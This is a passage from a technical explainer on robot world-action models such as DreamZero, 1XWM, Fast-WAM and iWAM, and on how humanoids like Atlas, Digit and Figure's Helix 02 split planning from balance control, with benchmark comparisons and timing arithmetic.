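Turning noise into a clip takes several steps because many different clips could follow from the same image. A robot at the shelf might reach for the box with its left hand first or its right. Pure noise doesn't indicate which, so the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, a blur with a faint hand on each side. After a few steps the partly denoised clip is closer to one version, and later steps fill in the detail. A single step would be much faster but would produce only the blur.

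An action chunk is also a list of numbers, so the same objective can train a network to generate actions. Each DreamZero chunk for the AgiBot has 48 sets of joint positions and lasts 1.6 seconds.

### From internet video to the robot's own hands

General-purpose video generators make poor robot footage. According to 1X, their clips often show the wrong depth or viewpoint, movements the robot's joints can't make, or objects that jump from place to place.

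1X dealt with this by training the generator in two stages. The first used 900 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, after which the model could depict general hand skills but had difficulty showing NEO performing them. The second used 70 hours of robot data, from which the model learned what NEO looks like and how it moves. More than 98% of the robot data was picking things up and putting them down, so the model's ability to do other tasks, such as ironing, must come mostly from the earlier video.

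1X also used a vision-language model to rewrite the captions at greater length, because many first-person datasets describe a clip in a few words, while video generators learn from detailed descriptions.

To check these choices, 1X generated videos from three sets of 500 starting images and prompts and asked people to accept or reject each video. Longer captions raised acceptance on all three sets. The human video raised acceptance for new tasks and for unfamiliar objects, but not for the pick-and-place scenes that the robot data already covered.

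Yu, Yuan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) put far more into this stage in *OpenWAM*. They started from Wan2.2-5B, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, and trained it on about 14,600 hours of robot and human video, half of it synthetic. The training took 14 days on 32 NVIDIA B200 processors and needed no action labels. They also made the generator causal, so that each stretch of video depends only on what came before. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step tabletop tasks in simulation, the finished policy succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a policy built on the original generator. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra video from that of the causal design.

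The NVIDIA team skipped the human-video stage and concentrated on variety in the robot data. Operators recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Once a task had appeared in 50 episodes, the team removed it from the list, so operators had to keep inventing new ones. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on varied data reached 50% average task progress on easy pick-and-place jobs, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same amount of repetitive data. Ye and colleagues suggest that the generator already predicts motion well but has to learn which joint movements produce which changes in the picture. Repeating one task many times would teach it little about that relationship.

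The size of the generator may also matter. In the same set of experiments, a 5-billion-parameter DreamZero reached only 21%, because errors in its videos carried over into its actions. But *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same name, found a gap of only 1.4 points between generators of 5 and 14 billion parameters. Its tests used simulated tasks like those in the training data, while DreamZero faced unfamiliar rooms and objects. A large generator may be worth using mainly in unfamiliar settings, though the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

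### Generating video, then working out the actions

Call the current observation o, the instruction c, the future video v and the actions a. A policy that predicts both video and actions can split the problem in two:

p(v, a | o, c) = p(v | o, c) × p(a | v, o)

The first factor is video prediction, or how likely each future is given the scene and the instruction. The second is inverse dynamics, or how likely each set of actions is given that future. 1XWM uses a separate network for each.

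1X's inverse dynamics model takes two frames, eight frames apart, and infers the movement that leads from one to the other. It first passes both through a network built to estimate depth, then generates the actions by flow matching. 1X trained it on 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random play and purposeless motions. To smooth the actions, the system averages them over several noise samples and overlapping pairs of frames.

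Yu and colleagues found evidence that aimless motion can be useful training data. They adapted a video predictor to four new simulated tasks and left the inverse dynamics model unchanged. When they trained the predictor only on successful demonstrations, the robot completed 21.5% of attempts. They then returned the simulator to states from the demonstrations and recorded what happened when the robot acted differently. Adding this data raised the success rate to 84.0%.

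When the inverse dynamics model also received the instruction and the robot's recent history, it reached only 47.0%, even with the extra data. One plausible reason is that the instruction let the model reproduce the robot's usual actions for a task instead of inferring the motion from the predicted frames.

On the NEO robot, 1XWM takes one camera image and a prompt. It needs 11 seconds to generate 5 seconds of video and another second to extract the actions, which the robot then carries out. If a box slipped one second into the motion, the plan would not change. 1X lists replanning from new images as future work.

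The company ran each of eight tasks 30 times. NEO succeeded at least once at steaming a shirt, ironing a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. It never succeeded at drawing a smiley face or pouring cereal, though zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

1X repeated six of these tasks with two reduced models. One lacked the human video, and the other lacked both the human video and the longer captions. On grabbing chips, the only task that resembled the robot data, all three models did about equally well. On scrubbing a dish, only the full model ever succeeded, and the other two misinterpreted the instruction. This fits the idea that human video helps most with tasks the robot data lacks. However, the evaluators knew which model they were running. 1X also did not try human video with short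 captions, so the results don't show how much human video helps by itself.

1X also found that the robot almost never succeeded when it executed visibly bad videos, and that choosing the best of several videos helped. A convincing video can still have inaccurate depth, which makes the hand stop short of the object or overshoot it.

### Generating video and actions together

DreamZero uses the same split in its mathematics but trains one network for both parts. The network receives noisy video latents and noisy actions together, with the same value of t, and denoises both in the same steps. Each action can therefore draw on the video while it is still being denoised. Ye and colleagues chose this design because separate networks can produce video and actions that don't match.

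In training, the network processes a recording in chunks and learns to reconstruct each one from noise, given the real chunks before it. On the robot, it encodes the instruction, the joint positions and the last several seconds of camera images, then generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and actions.

After the robot carries out the actions, the system discards the predicted frames and stores the real camera images in its memory. A video generator that builds on its own output accumulates errors, so a box predicted slightly too far left in one chunk may be further off in the next. Real images remove such errors before each new prediction, so if the box has slipped in the robot's hands, the next chunk starts from the box's actual position.

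A basic version was too slow, taking 5.7 seconds on one processor to compute each chunk, more than three times as long as the resulting motion lasted. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors by running computations in parallel, reusing earlier results and lowering numerical precision. The robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk. The model now updates about seven times a second, which is fast enough to steer the arms but not to keep a legged robot upright.

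Part of the gain came from cutting the number of denoising steps. On a table-clearing task, the ordinary model scored 83% task progress with four steps and 52% with one. DreamZero-Flash, a version trained to produce clean actions while the video is still mostly noise, scored 74% with one step. So the model seems to need some information about the future to produce good actions, but not a fully denoised video.

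DreamZero's main baselines were two vision-language-action models (VLAs), NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. For the AgiBot tests, both had trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots before training on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. The scores are average task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Test | Tasks and runs | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
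|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G1, tasks in the training data | 10 tasks, 8 runs each | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot G1, tasks absent from it | 10 tasks, 8 runs each | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, tasks absent from it | 20 tasks, 2 runs each | 49% | 33% |

All the tests on the AgiBot used rooms and objects that were new to DreamZero. The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands, and progress varied widely, reaching 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin. DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA on the AgiBot, but about 1.5 times as much on the Franka. Full successes were much rarer. On new Franka tasks, DreamZero completed 9 of its 40 runs, against 5 for GR00T and 3 for π0.5. These counts are too small to estimate its lead with much precision.

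Ye and colleagues also tested whether DreamZero won only because it was bigger. They built a VLA of the same size, starting from a vision-language network with no robot training, and it made no progress on easy pick-and-place. This is good evidence that starting from a video generator helps a policy learn from varied data. But the experiment used about an eighth as many training examples as the main one, so it doesn't rule out a VLA catching up with more training. After further training on single tasks, DreamZero did about as well as the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, which had 33 and 40 hours of demonstrations respectively. It stayed well ahead at packing fruit, which had only 12 hours.

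When DreamZero failed, it was usually because the network predicted the wrong video and the robot accurately carried out what it showed. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generators should make better robots. But the same network produces both the video and the actions, so an error in interpreting the instruction could spoil both at once, and close agreement between them doesn't prove that the video guides the actions.

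### Searching over actions

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a policy closer to the MPC of the last section, with a learned predictor in place of the physics. It starts from an encoder, a network that turns video into features. The encoder learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video instead of reproducing every pixel. Its training data included more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

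The developers then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video. This network predicts the next features from the current ones and a proposed action. The encoder and this network together make up V-JEPA 2-AC (AC for "action-conditioned").

The computer chooses actions by searching with the predictor. For the box job, the goal could be a picture of the box on the table. The computer uses the predictor to predict the features that many different action sequences would lead to, and picks the sequence that comes closest to the features of the goal. As in MPC, the robot performs only the first part of the sequence before the computer searches again. Franka arms handled objects this way without training on the specific tasks.

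Such a system can compare the predicted results of pulling the box and lifting it. An engineer can change the goal without retraining. But someone has to supply a goal that the computer can score, and the search takes time. Ye and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a search-based method to match DreamZero's seven updates a second.

The predictor also has to be accurate for unusual actions, because the search will propose them. Successful demonstrations rarely include such actions. Yu and colleagues tested a similar predictor that outputs video on 16 different action sequences from the same starting state. They checked whether each predicted video was closer to the actual outcome of its own sequence than to the other 15 outcomes. A predictor trained only on demonstrations passed 21.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 6%. When they trained it on recordings of alternative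 actions instead, it passed 71.3% of the time. With the weaker predictor, a search would often be comparing actions whose predicted outcomes it couldn't reliably distinguish.

Predicting features also means choosing which features to use. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of features inside otherwise matched policies. Encoders that combine several frames, including one from the V-JEPA family, did better on familiar tasks, but encoders that process each frame separately did better when the lighting, camera or layout changed. The relations between frames that an encoder fixes in advance may become unreliable once the scene looks different.

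### Predicting video only in training

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fast-WAM* whether the robot needs to generate video at all. Learning to predict video might teach a network how objects move, and the network would keep that knowledge even if it stopped generating video.

Fast-WAM joins the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 generator to a smaller action network. They exchange information through attention, an operation by which one part of the input can draw on another. During training, the generator learns to predict future frames while the action network learns to predict actions:

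total loss = action loss + λ × video loss

Both losses are the flow-matching loss given earlier, and λ sets the weight of the video loss. A mask stops the action network from reading the future frames, so it has to rely on the generator's features for the current image. On the robot, the computer passes the current image through the generator once and generates a chunk of 32 actions. This takes 0.19 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 0.81 seconds for a version that generates the video first.

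| Route to actions | Example | What the computer does for each chunk | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, then actions | 1XWM | Generates a clip, then infers the actions | Slow, and a bad clip gives bad actions |
| Video and actions together | DreamZero | Removes noise from both in the same steps | Needs powerful processors and depends on good video |
| Search over actions | V-JEPA 2-AC | Predicts the results of many candidate actions and keeps the best | Needs a goal to score against and time to search |
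| Video in training only | Fast-WAM | Processes the current image once, then generates actions | Has no predicted future to draw on |

### Does generating the future help?

To find out, Yuan and colleagues built three variants of Fast-WAM that were as similar as possible. One generates video and actions together, as DreamZero does. Another generates video first, as 1XWM does. The third never trains on video prediction, though it still starts from the pretrained generator. They tested Fast-WAM and the three variants on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for two arms, and on LIBERO, which has 40 tasks for one arm.

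| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Dropping video prediction at run time barely changed the average scores, while dropping it from training lowered them by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far below the other three. The team concluded that predicting video is valuable mainly for training the network.

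However, results varied widely between tasks in ways the averages don't show. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in at least 90% of trials, while the two versions that generate video succeeded in 50% to 57%. On moving a can next to a pot, those two versions succeeded in at least 97% of trials and Fast-WAM in about 89%. Generating video of the future evidently changed what the robot did, sometimes for the worse.

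Yu and colleagues got a similar result with four designs that share one generator. Average success on LIBERO was 98.6% when the model generated video first, 97.6% when it generated video and actions together, and 96.8% when it generated actions first. It was 98.0% when the model generated future video and future actions without using either to generate the other. But in both studies the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. A policy trained on hundreds of demonstrations of nearly the same task may not need to predict what will happen.

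Tang and colleagues therefore also tested unfamiliar conditions. They compared two pairs of policies within Fast-WAM's framework. The relevant difference within each pair was whether the policy could use the generated video to choose its actions. On familiar tasks with a simulated GR-1 humanoid, access to the video lowered success by 2 to 4 points. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as camera angle, lighting and layout, it raised success by about 15 points.

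Tang and colleagues also altered the generated video while the policies were running. Adding noise, even at the strongest level they tried, changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the earlier and later parts of the predicted future cut success by 24 to 32 points under the changed conditions, and by 6 to 11 points on familiar tasks. They infer that the policies use the order of events and largely ignore the details. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separately trained policies, because only the video changed. But the reordered video is also unlike anything in the training data, which may explain part of the drop.

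The strongest challenge to Fast-WAM came in November 2026 from *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026). It compared a policy of the Fast-WAM type with one that generates video first, using the same generator and the same size of action network for both. Both policies were trained on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a Franka arm in 564 scenes. They were then tested in places absent from the data, on three simulated and three real tasks, with at least 20 runs of each.

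| Test | Fast-WAM design | Video, then actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO, altered tasks | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| DROID, new places in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID, new places on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The Fast-WAM policy often handled the wrong object, or missed its grasp on the right one and did not try again. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of runs but never all three. The other policy placed all three in 85% of runs.

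This strongly suggests that predicting the future can help a lot in unfamiliar places, but it can't explain the whole gap. The VLA π0.5, which generates no video, scored 65.0% on the same simulated tasks. It had trained on much more robot data, so the comparison isn't even, but a policy can evidently do fairly well there without predicting the future. Some of Fast-WAM's collapse probably comes from how its design learns from varied data. Predicting the future doesn't handle every kind of change either. When LIBERO-PRO moved the objects to new starting positions, both designs failed in about nine out of ten attempts or more.

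These studies broadly agree that generating video at run time adds little on familiar tasks and helps on unfamiliar ones, although estimates of the benefit range from a few points to more than 80. They disagree more about training. Yuan and colleagues found that learning to predict video helped even on familiar tasks, while Tang and colleagues found that it hurt on those tasks and raised success on LIBERO-Plus only from 78.0% to 81.2%. Tang and colleagues made this comparison in a different framework from Fast-WAM's, which may explain the disagreement. The framework seems to matter a great deal in any case, since their 78.0% policy, which never learned to predict video, slightly beat all six designs they had first compared in the Fast-WAM framework.

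### Using the future without drawing it

Kapoor and colleagues ran the video generator for a single step on DROID and passed its internal features to the action network, but got less than 3% success in simulation. They tried a shortcut that would make sense if the details of the video hardly matter, since a robot might then get most of the benefit from a rough version.

They identified two causes. One is the averaging problem described earlier, since a single step from pure noise gives a blend of all possible futures. The other is that the generated future may not match the demonstrated actions during training. If the demonstrator lifted the box with the left hand first, but the random noise leads to a future in which the right hand goes first, the action network has to produce left-handed actions from right-handed features, so it learns to ignore the features. Even fully generated videos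 did not fix this, because they could also show a different future from the demonstration.

Their own system, iWAM, addresses both causes. They trained the generator to turn noise into a clip in one step, and to turn a clip back into the noise that would produce it. In training, the computer takes the real future from a demonstration, finds its noise, and runs one step forward from that noise, so the features match the demonstrated actions. On the robot, the computer starts from random noise and takes one step, and the actions follow whichever future that noise produces.

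iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID runs, close to the 96.7% of the policy that generates full video. A faster variant reached 91.7% in simulation, with about a sixth of the delay. On the real robot, that variant succeeded in 51 of 60 runs, against 48 for full video, which is too close to rank them.

*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) proposes another compromise, in which the model predicts a short series of compact codes for the intended movement and the action network uses these instead of future frames. Wang and colleagues also favour basing the actions on the predicted future, and they remove noise from the video and the actions in step.

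The choice of design depends mainly on where the robot will work. In a factory cell where every box and shelf appears in the training data, the Fast-WAM design is fast and loses little performance. In a home, the evidence favours designs that predict the future in some form, and iWAM suggests that they need not be slow. A team can compare the two designs most easily by keeping some rooms and objects out of the training data and testing both designs there, since tests in familiar settings would probably show no difference. NVIDIA has released DreamZero's weights, and both OpenWAM projects have released code that lets a team switch between these designs. None of the controlled comparisons used a robot that had to keep its balance while it worked.

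## Deciding what plans the task and what keeps the robot upright

Most humanoids use layers of control because a policy that generates video is too slow to prevent a fall, and which box to fetch can't be determined from the joint angles a balance controller uses. An upper layer uses camera images and an instruction to choose commands, which it periodically sends to a lower layer. The lower layer carries them out while keeping the robot upright. The designer has to decide which jobs belong to each layer and what form the commands should take.

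### How long balance can wait

The earlier robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, so a balance error, measured as the distance between the capture point and the centre of pressure, grows by a factor of e^(3.3t) if left uncorrected for t seconds. The robot has to step once this error exceeds 12 centimetres, the distance to its toes.

| Time between decisions | Example | Growth of the error | Largest starting error that stays under 12 cm |
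|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | Small network, 1,000 updates a second | 1.003 times | 12.0 cm |
| 20 ms | MPC or network, 50 updates a second | 1.07 times | 11.2 cm |
| 143 ms | DreamZero | 1.6 times | 7.5 cm |
| 0.8 s | Atlas's visual policy in 2025 | 14 times | 0.9 cm |
| 5 s | 1XWM | 15 million times | 8 nanometres |

The DreamZero row is optimistic. Ye and colleagues reached seven updates a second. At that rate, if a push comes just after one camera image, the next image arrives up to 143 milliseconds later, and the model then takes another 150 milliseconds to compute its response. By then the error has grown about 2.6 times.

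At 0.8 seconds the robot could lose its balance without any push. Even after filtering, the velocity estimate on the MIT team's Atlas left an error of about 4 millimetres at the capture point. That error would grow 14-fold to 5.6 centimetres, nearly half the margin at the toes. 1X needed about 12 seconds of computing for each 5 seconds of motion with 1XWM, so another controller has to keep NEO standing the whole time.

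The spring rule at each joint can't keep the robot upright alone. For a 90-kilogram robot of this height, the toppling torque from gravity rises by about 795 newton-metres per radian of forward lean. Two ankles, each with the gain of 200 from the earlier example, resist with only 400 newton-metres per radian. Stiffer ankles would hold a small lean, but only until the centre of pressure reached the toes.

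So a slow visual policy needs a faster controller beneath it. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether that controller should be an MPC, a small trained network, or a fast part of one larger network. Atlas has used both an MPC and a trained network.

### Atlas from 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Boston Dynamics described a policy for Atlas that it had developed with the Toyota Research Institute. The 450-million-parameter network learned by flow matching, like the video policies above, but generated only actions. It took in images 30 times a second, along with proprioception and an instruction, and predicted 48 actions at once, enough for 1.6 seconds of motion. Atlas normally executed 24 of them before the network predicted again, so it received 30 targets a second but a new prediction only every 0.8 seconds.

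Each action gave positions and orientations for the hands, feet and torso, plus settings for the neck and grippers, but no torques or contact forces. The policy sent these targets through the interface human operators used to teleoperate the robot, which relied on Atlas's MPC to keep the robot balanced and stop its limbs from colliding. In the box job, the network would have set where the feet went and when the grippers closed, and the MPC would have calculated how hard each foot had to push.

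The interface also limited what the policy could learn. In the first version, the operator had hand controllers and a chest tracker, and Atlas could crouch and reach but not take steps. Boston Dynamics then put trackers on the operator's feet and added foot targets to the policy's actions. The company could reuse network designs from its earlier work on standing robots because only the list of outputs had to change.

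This division had practical benefits. Each target came with a time at which the robot should reach it, so engineers could speed up a learned behaviour by changing the times, without retraining. They found that Atlas could usually work 1.5 to 2 times faster than the human demonstrations without doing much worse. They could also train on data from a test stand with only the upper half of an Atlas, by leaving out the targets for the torso and feet.

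Within a year the Atlas team had stopped using MPC. Alberto Rodriguez, the director of robot behaviour for Atlas, wrote in May 2026 that the team had "shifted entirely to RL without looking back".

Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi give reasons for using RL for the fridge lift, although they don't compare it with MPC directly. Their main reason is that a heavy object touches the robot in many places. The fridge settles between the torso, arms and hands a little differently each time, and the robot can't measure its weight until it is holding it. An MPC controller would need a model of all these contacts and, in most designs, a schedule for them. When running on the robot, the RL policy needs neither, because it adjusts to the load through proprioception.

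Another reason is that the team wants to train and deploy a new behaviour in as little as a day. It can already train a policy one day and try it on the robot the next. This speed depends on a simulator that closely matches the robot, and the new Atlas is easier to model because it uses only two types of actuator.

Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise policies trained on demonstrations. They say that these policies rely too much on constant camera feedback, make contact mostly with the robot's fingertips, and handle mostly light objects. This criticism applies to the upper layer, which includes policies like the 2025 Atlas one, so it isn't part of the case against MPC.

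Rodriguez's remark about shifting to RL concerns the lower layer, where the MPC used to be. It doesn't mean that RL now chooses Atlas's tasks. In the fridge lift, an animation supplied the motion, so the demonstration is good evidence of what the new lower layer can do but little evidence of how well it works under a visual policy.

Some later accounts still describe the old arrangement. On 1 June 2026 the newsletter atomsfrontier wrote that an MPC kept Atlas balanced as it lifted a washing machine, by solving an optimisation problem every few milliseconds. The newsletter lists Boston Dynamics' 2025 post among its sources, which probably explains the discrepancy. Rodriguez's account deserves more weight because he runs the team.

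The reports on the wheeled Atlas of November 2026 are harder to interpret. According to *The Robot Report*, as quoted by Slashdot, classical motor control was used "for baseline stability" and whole-body RL for reacting to events. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) mentions only RL and transfer from simulation. O'Shei (2026), in *Atlas on wheels makes the case for hybrid locomotion*, interprets the RL policy as running on top of classical motor controllers.

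That seems the most likely reading. RL policies for humanoids usually output joint targets, and a conventional control loop at each motor tracks them. If that is the case here, the model-based part sits below the whole-body layer, and the reports are consistent with what Rodriguez wrote. But motor loops alone wouldn't keep a robot upright on two wheels, so "baseline stability" may refer to more than those loops. None of the three reports mentions MPC.

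### How other humanoids divide the work

Other developers have also put a trained network in the lower layer, but they send it different commands.

Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the network that balances the company's humanoid, Digit. The network is an LSTM, a type that retains information between time steps, with fewer than a million parameters. Agility trained it entirely in simulation, covering decades of simulated time in three or four days. The network receives target positions and orientations for the hands and torso and computes everything else, including when to take a step.

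Most comparable networks take a walking speed as their command, because speed is easier to train for. Small errors then add up, and the layer above has to keep correcting the robot's course. Digit's network takes a target position instead and is meant to return there after a shove, but this requires an estimate of the robot's own position. Many networks also take joint angles for the arms, so the layer above has to know how the robot is built. If the command is a hand position instead, it can come almost directly from an object detector.

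Digit picked out groceries in roughly this way at an NVIDIA conference. A detector found the items, and a state machine, a program that moves through defined stages, managed the sequence of targets. Agility Robotics has also used Google's Gemini model to supply the commands. In the grocery demonstration, Digit combined learned balance with an engineered task sequence, the reverse of Atlas in 2025.

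Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three networks. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction and outputs a goal as learned features. System 1 combines this goal with camera images, touch and proprioception, and outputs target angles for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, which has 10 million parameters, tracks those targets and keeps the robot balanced, updating 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

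Helix 02 is better described as three learned layers than as "a single neural system", Figure's term for it. Trained networks do cover the whole route from camera to joints. But Figure trained System 0 separately from Systems 1 and 2, on joint and body motion without images, and engineers chose the joint targets that connect it to System 1.

Joint targets give the upper layer a lot of freedom. In a four-minute kitchen demonstration of Helix 02, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted a dishwasher door with its foot because its hands were full. Digit's interface has no target for a hip or a foot, so a policy above it would have difficulty commanding either movement. Figure published no error rate or number of attempts, as The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out, so it is unknown how often Helix 02 succeeds at such movements.

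Joint targets also have a weakness, which is that the robot doesn't reach them exactly. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on OLI, a full-sized humanoid from LimX Dynamics. Its world-action model outputs reference angles for the body's 31 joints, and a separate tracking controller follows them as far as balance and contact allow. The joints ended up 4.4 degrees from the reference on average, compared with 0.65 degrees on ALOHA, a stationary pair of arms. An error of 4.4 degrees at the shoulder of a 60-centimetre arm puts the hand off by 4.6 centimetres, which is enough to miss the edge of a box. Lag accounts for some of the gap on OLI, but the gap was still 2.9 degrees when the references were hardly changing.

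HWAM addresses the gap by learning to predict where the joints will actually end up, as well as the references it sends. On a task that involved handling a plush toy while moving about, this raised the success rate from 55.0% to 73.3% when the model was also trained to predict video from motion and motion from video. But with a more ordinary mixture of video and action training, adding the joint prediction lowered success from 60.0% to 45.5%. Like Fast-WAM, HWAM generates no video when it runs on the robot.

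Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the lower layer in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*. Their network, which they call a behaviour world model, predicts the robot's next body state and the next command it is likely to receive. It doesn't predict images, so it isn't a visual world model or a world-action model in the sense used here. The network controls a Unitree G1 at 50 updates a second, following reference motions from a human operator or a higher-level policy.

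The team deliberately left out cameras. They argue that a surface can't affect the robot's motion until the robot touches it, and that the joints then register the contact more directly than a camera would. This is right about the forces acting at that moment, but a robot often needs to prepare for contact, for example by leaning back before it takes a heavy box. A layer without vision can only do that if the commands from the layer above it include the lean.

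Predicting the next command provides a check on the upper layer. The network predicts several groups of plausible commands from the robot's recent movements and contacts. If the actual command is more than a set distance from the centre of the nearest group, a filter moves it towards the centre until it is within that distance. In simulation, Cheng and colleagues tested 136 physically implausible motions, such as sitting on a missing support. The robot got through 83.1% of them without a fall or dangerous collision, compared with 50.0% to 70.6% for three other tracking networks.

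They also sent one operator's movements to two real G1 robots at the same time. The robot with the new network lifted a box and held it. The other, which ran an earlier tracking network called SONIC, copied the lifting motion but dropped the box. The commands described only movement, so each lower layer had to supply the squeezing force itself.

| System | What is learned | What is engineered | Is "end-to-end" accurate? |
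|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2025 | The route from images and an instruction to hand, foot and torso targets | The MPC and the interface to it | For the policy, but not for the whole robot |
| Atlas fridge lift, 2026 | Whole-body control and adaptation to the load | The animation it follows | No, because the task and motion come from outside the network |
| Digit | Balance, stepping and reaching | The command format, and the task sequence in the grocery demonstration | No |
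| Helix 02 | All three layers | The joint targets between Systems 1 and 0 | Learned from camera to joints, but as three networks |
| HWAM on OLI | The route from images and an instruction to joint references | The split between layers and the joint servos | Only as far as the references |
| GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 | Balance, tracking and the prediction of plausible commands | The filter's rule and limit, and the joint springs | No, because it has no cameras and doesn't choose the task |

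Boston Dynamics called its 2025 policies end-to-end, and by the usual definition they were, since one network mapped sensor input to actions. But an "action" can be anything from a torque to a hand position, so the term doesn't specify how much control is still needed between the network's output and the motors. A buyer should ask what the network outputs and what turns that into motor commands.

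### One network or separate layers

Figure supports a unified system, arguing that the parts of a humanoid's body constantly affect one another. Lifting something changes the robot's balance, and stepping forward changes what it can reach. Older systems used separate controllers for walking and handling objects. The robot would walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again, and switching between controllers was slow and fragile.

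This is a good reason to control the arms and legs together, but a much weaker reason to combine slow decisions with fast ones, which Helix 02 itself keeps separate. The lower layers of Digit and the G1 also control the whole body at once, so they avoid the handovers even though they are separate from whatever chooses the task.

Another argument for one network is that errors accumulate across the boundary between layers. Ye and colleagues make this argument against systems in which a large model instructs a library of skills, and they add that such systems need a dependable interface between reasoning and movement. The 4.4-degree gap on OLI shows that the problem also occurs when the commands are precise numbers. HWAM addresses this by training the upper layer on what the lower layer actually does. That can work, but it makes the upper layer more dependent on one controller, and a team that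 later replaces the controller may have to retrain both layers.

The best argument for separate layers is probably that they learn from different data. Learning to balance takes practice with falling, which is easy to do in a simulator. Figure used more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel for System 0. Handling cardboard, cloth and dishes is harder to simulate well, so the upper layer learns mostly from video and from recordings of robots at work. Few of those recordings come from humanoids that walk while they use their hands, so a single network would have to learn to coordinate the two largely from that small set.

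Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *WholeBodyWAM* and tested a way to act on it. They adapted DreamZero to a simulated G1, with SONIC as the balancing layer. One version resized DreamZero's list of outputs to fit the humanoid. The other kept DreamZero's existing outputs for the arms and hands and added a separate group for the body. This group has 46 numbers with fixed physical meanings, such as pelvis height or forward speed, and ten spare places for commands that only one controller uses.

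The second, structured version also changes how strongly the arm's motion influences the body's. At each moment, the computer calculates how fast the hand could move in its current direction and compares that with the fastest speed any arm posture would allow at the same spot. If the arm can reach only 30% of that speed, the model strengthens the connection from arm outputs to body outputs, so the robot is more likely to bend or step. With the same 15,000 extra demonstrations, the resized version succeeded in 73.6% of simulated attempts and the structured version in 91.9%. The command format and the stronger connection clearly helped together, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

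A well-defined boundary should also make the lower layer easier to replace, as Boston Dynamics had to do when it gave up MPC. In simulation, WholeBodyWAM averaged 89.2% across three different balancing controllers. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately for each controller, so a shared command format reduces the work of changing controllers but doesn't eliminate it.

The last argument for layers is that the robot can stay upright when the upper layer makes a mistake. Agility Robotics describes Digit's network as an "always on" safety layer for this reason. The results from GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 partly support the idea, but the robot still fell or had a dangerous collision in about one in six implausible motions. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter detects unfamiliar commands, which are not necessarily the risky ones. A familiar command can be dangerous in the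 wrong place. The robot can also crush the box without losing its balance.

On balance, the evidence favours a layered system for now, mainly because of the data. The timing argument could weaken as computers improve, since cutting DreamZero's computing time tenfold would bring it close to the speed of today's balancing networks. None of these projects trained both a single network and a layered system on the same humanoid with the same data, so it remains uncertain how much the boundary between layers reduces performance.

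A team that uses layers can decide where to put the boundary by asking what could go wrong before the upper layer's next decision. The robot could lose its balance, but it could also lose its grip. A box that slips from its hands falls 10 centimetres in 143 milliseconds and, from table height, hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A policy that decides every 0.8 seconds can't catch it, so the reflex that tightens the grip belongs in the lower layer along with balance control.

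The team can then check the interface by having a person do the job through it, with the same camera views and commands the policy will have. Boston Dynamics' operators couldn't make Atlas step until the company added foot targets, and a policy using the earlier interface couldn't have done so either.

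## Moving from simulation or video to the real robot

A controller that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. Engineers call the difference in performance the sim-to-real gap. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute it to small errors in things like friction, delay and sensor noise, which add up until the robot fails.

What has to match reality depends on the approach. An MPC uses its model of the robot for every plan, so the masses, friction and motor behaviour in that model have to be accurate while the robot runs. An RL policy doesn't use a model after training, so the real values have to resemble the conditions it was trained in. A policy built on a video generator has to predict futures that the particular robot can bring about, but video of human hands contains little information about a robot's joints.

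### Measuring the robot for MPC

Engineers usually start with the design files, which give the mass and shape of each part. They then adjust these numbers until the model reproduces motions they have measured, a process called system identification.

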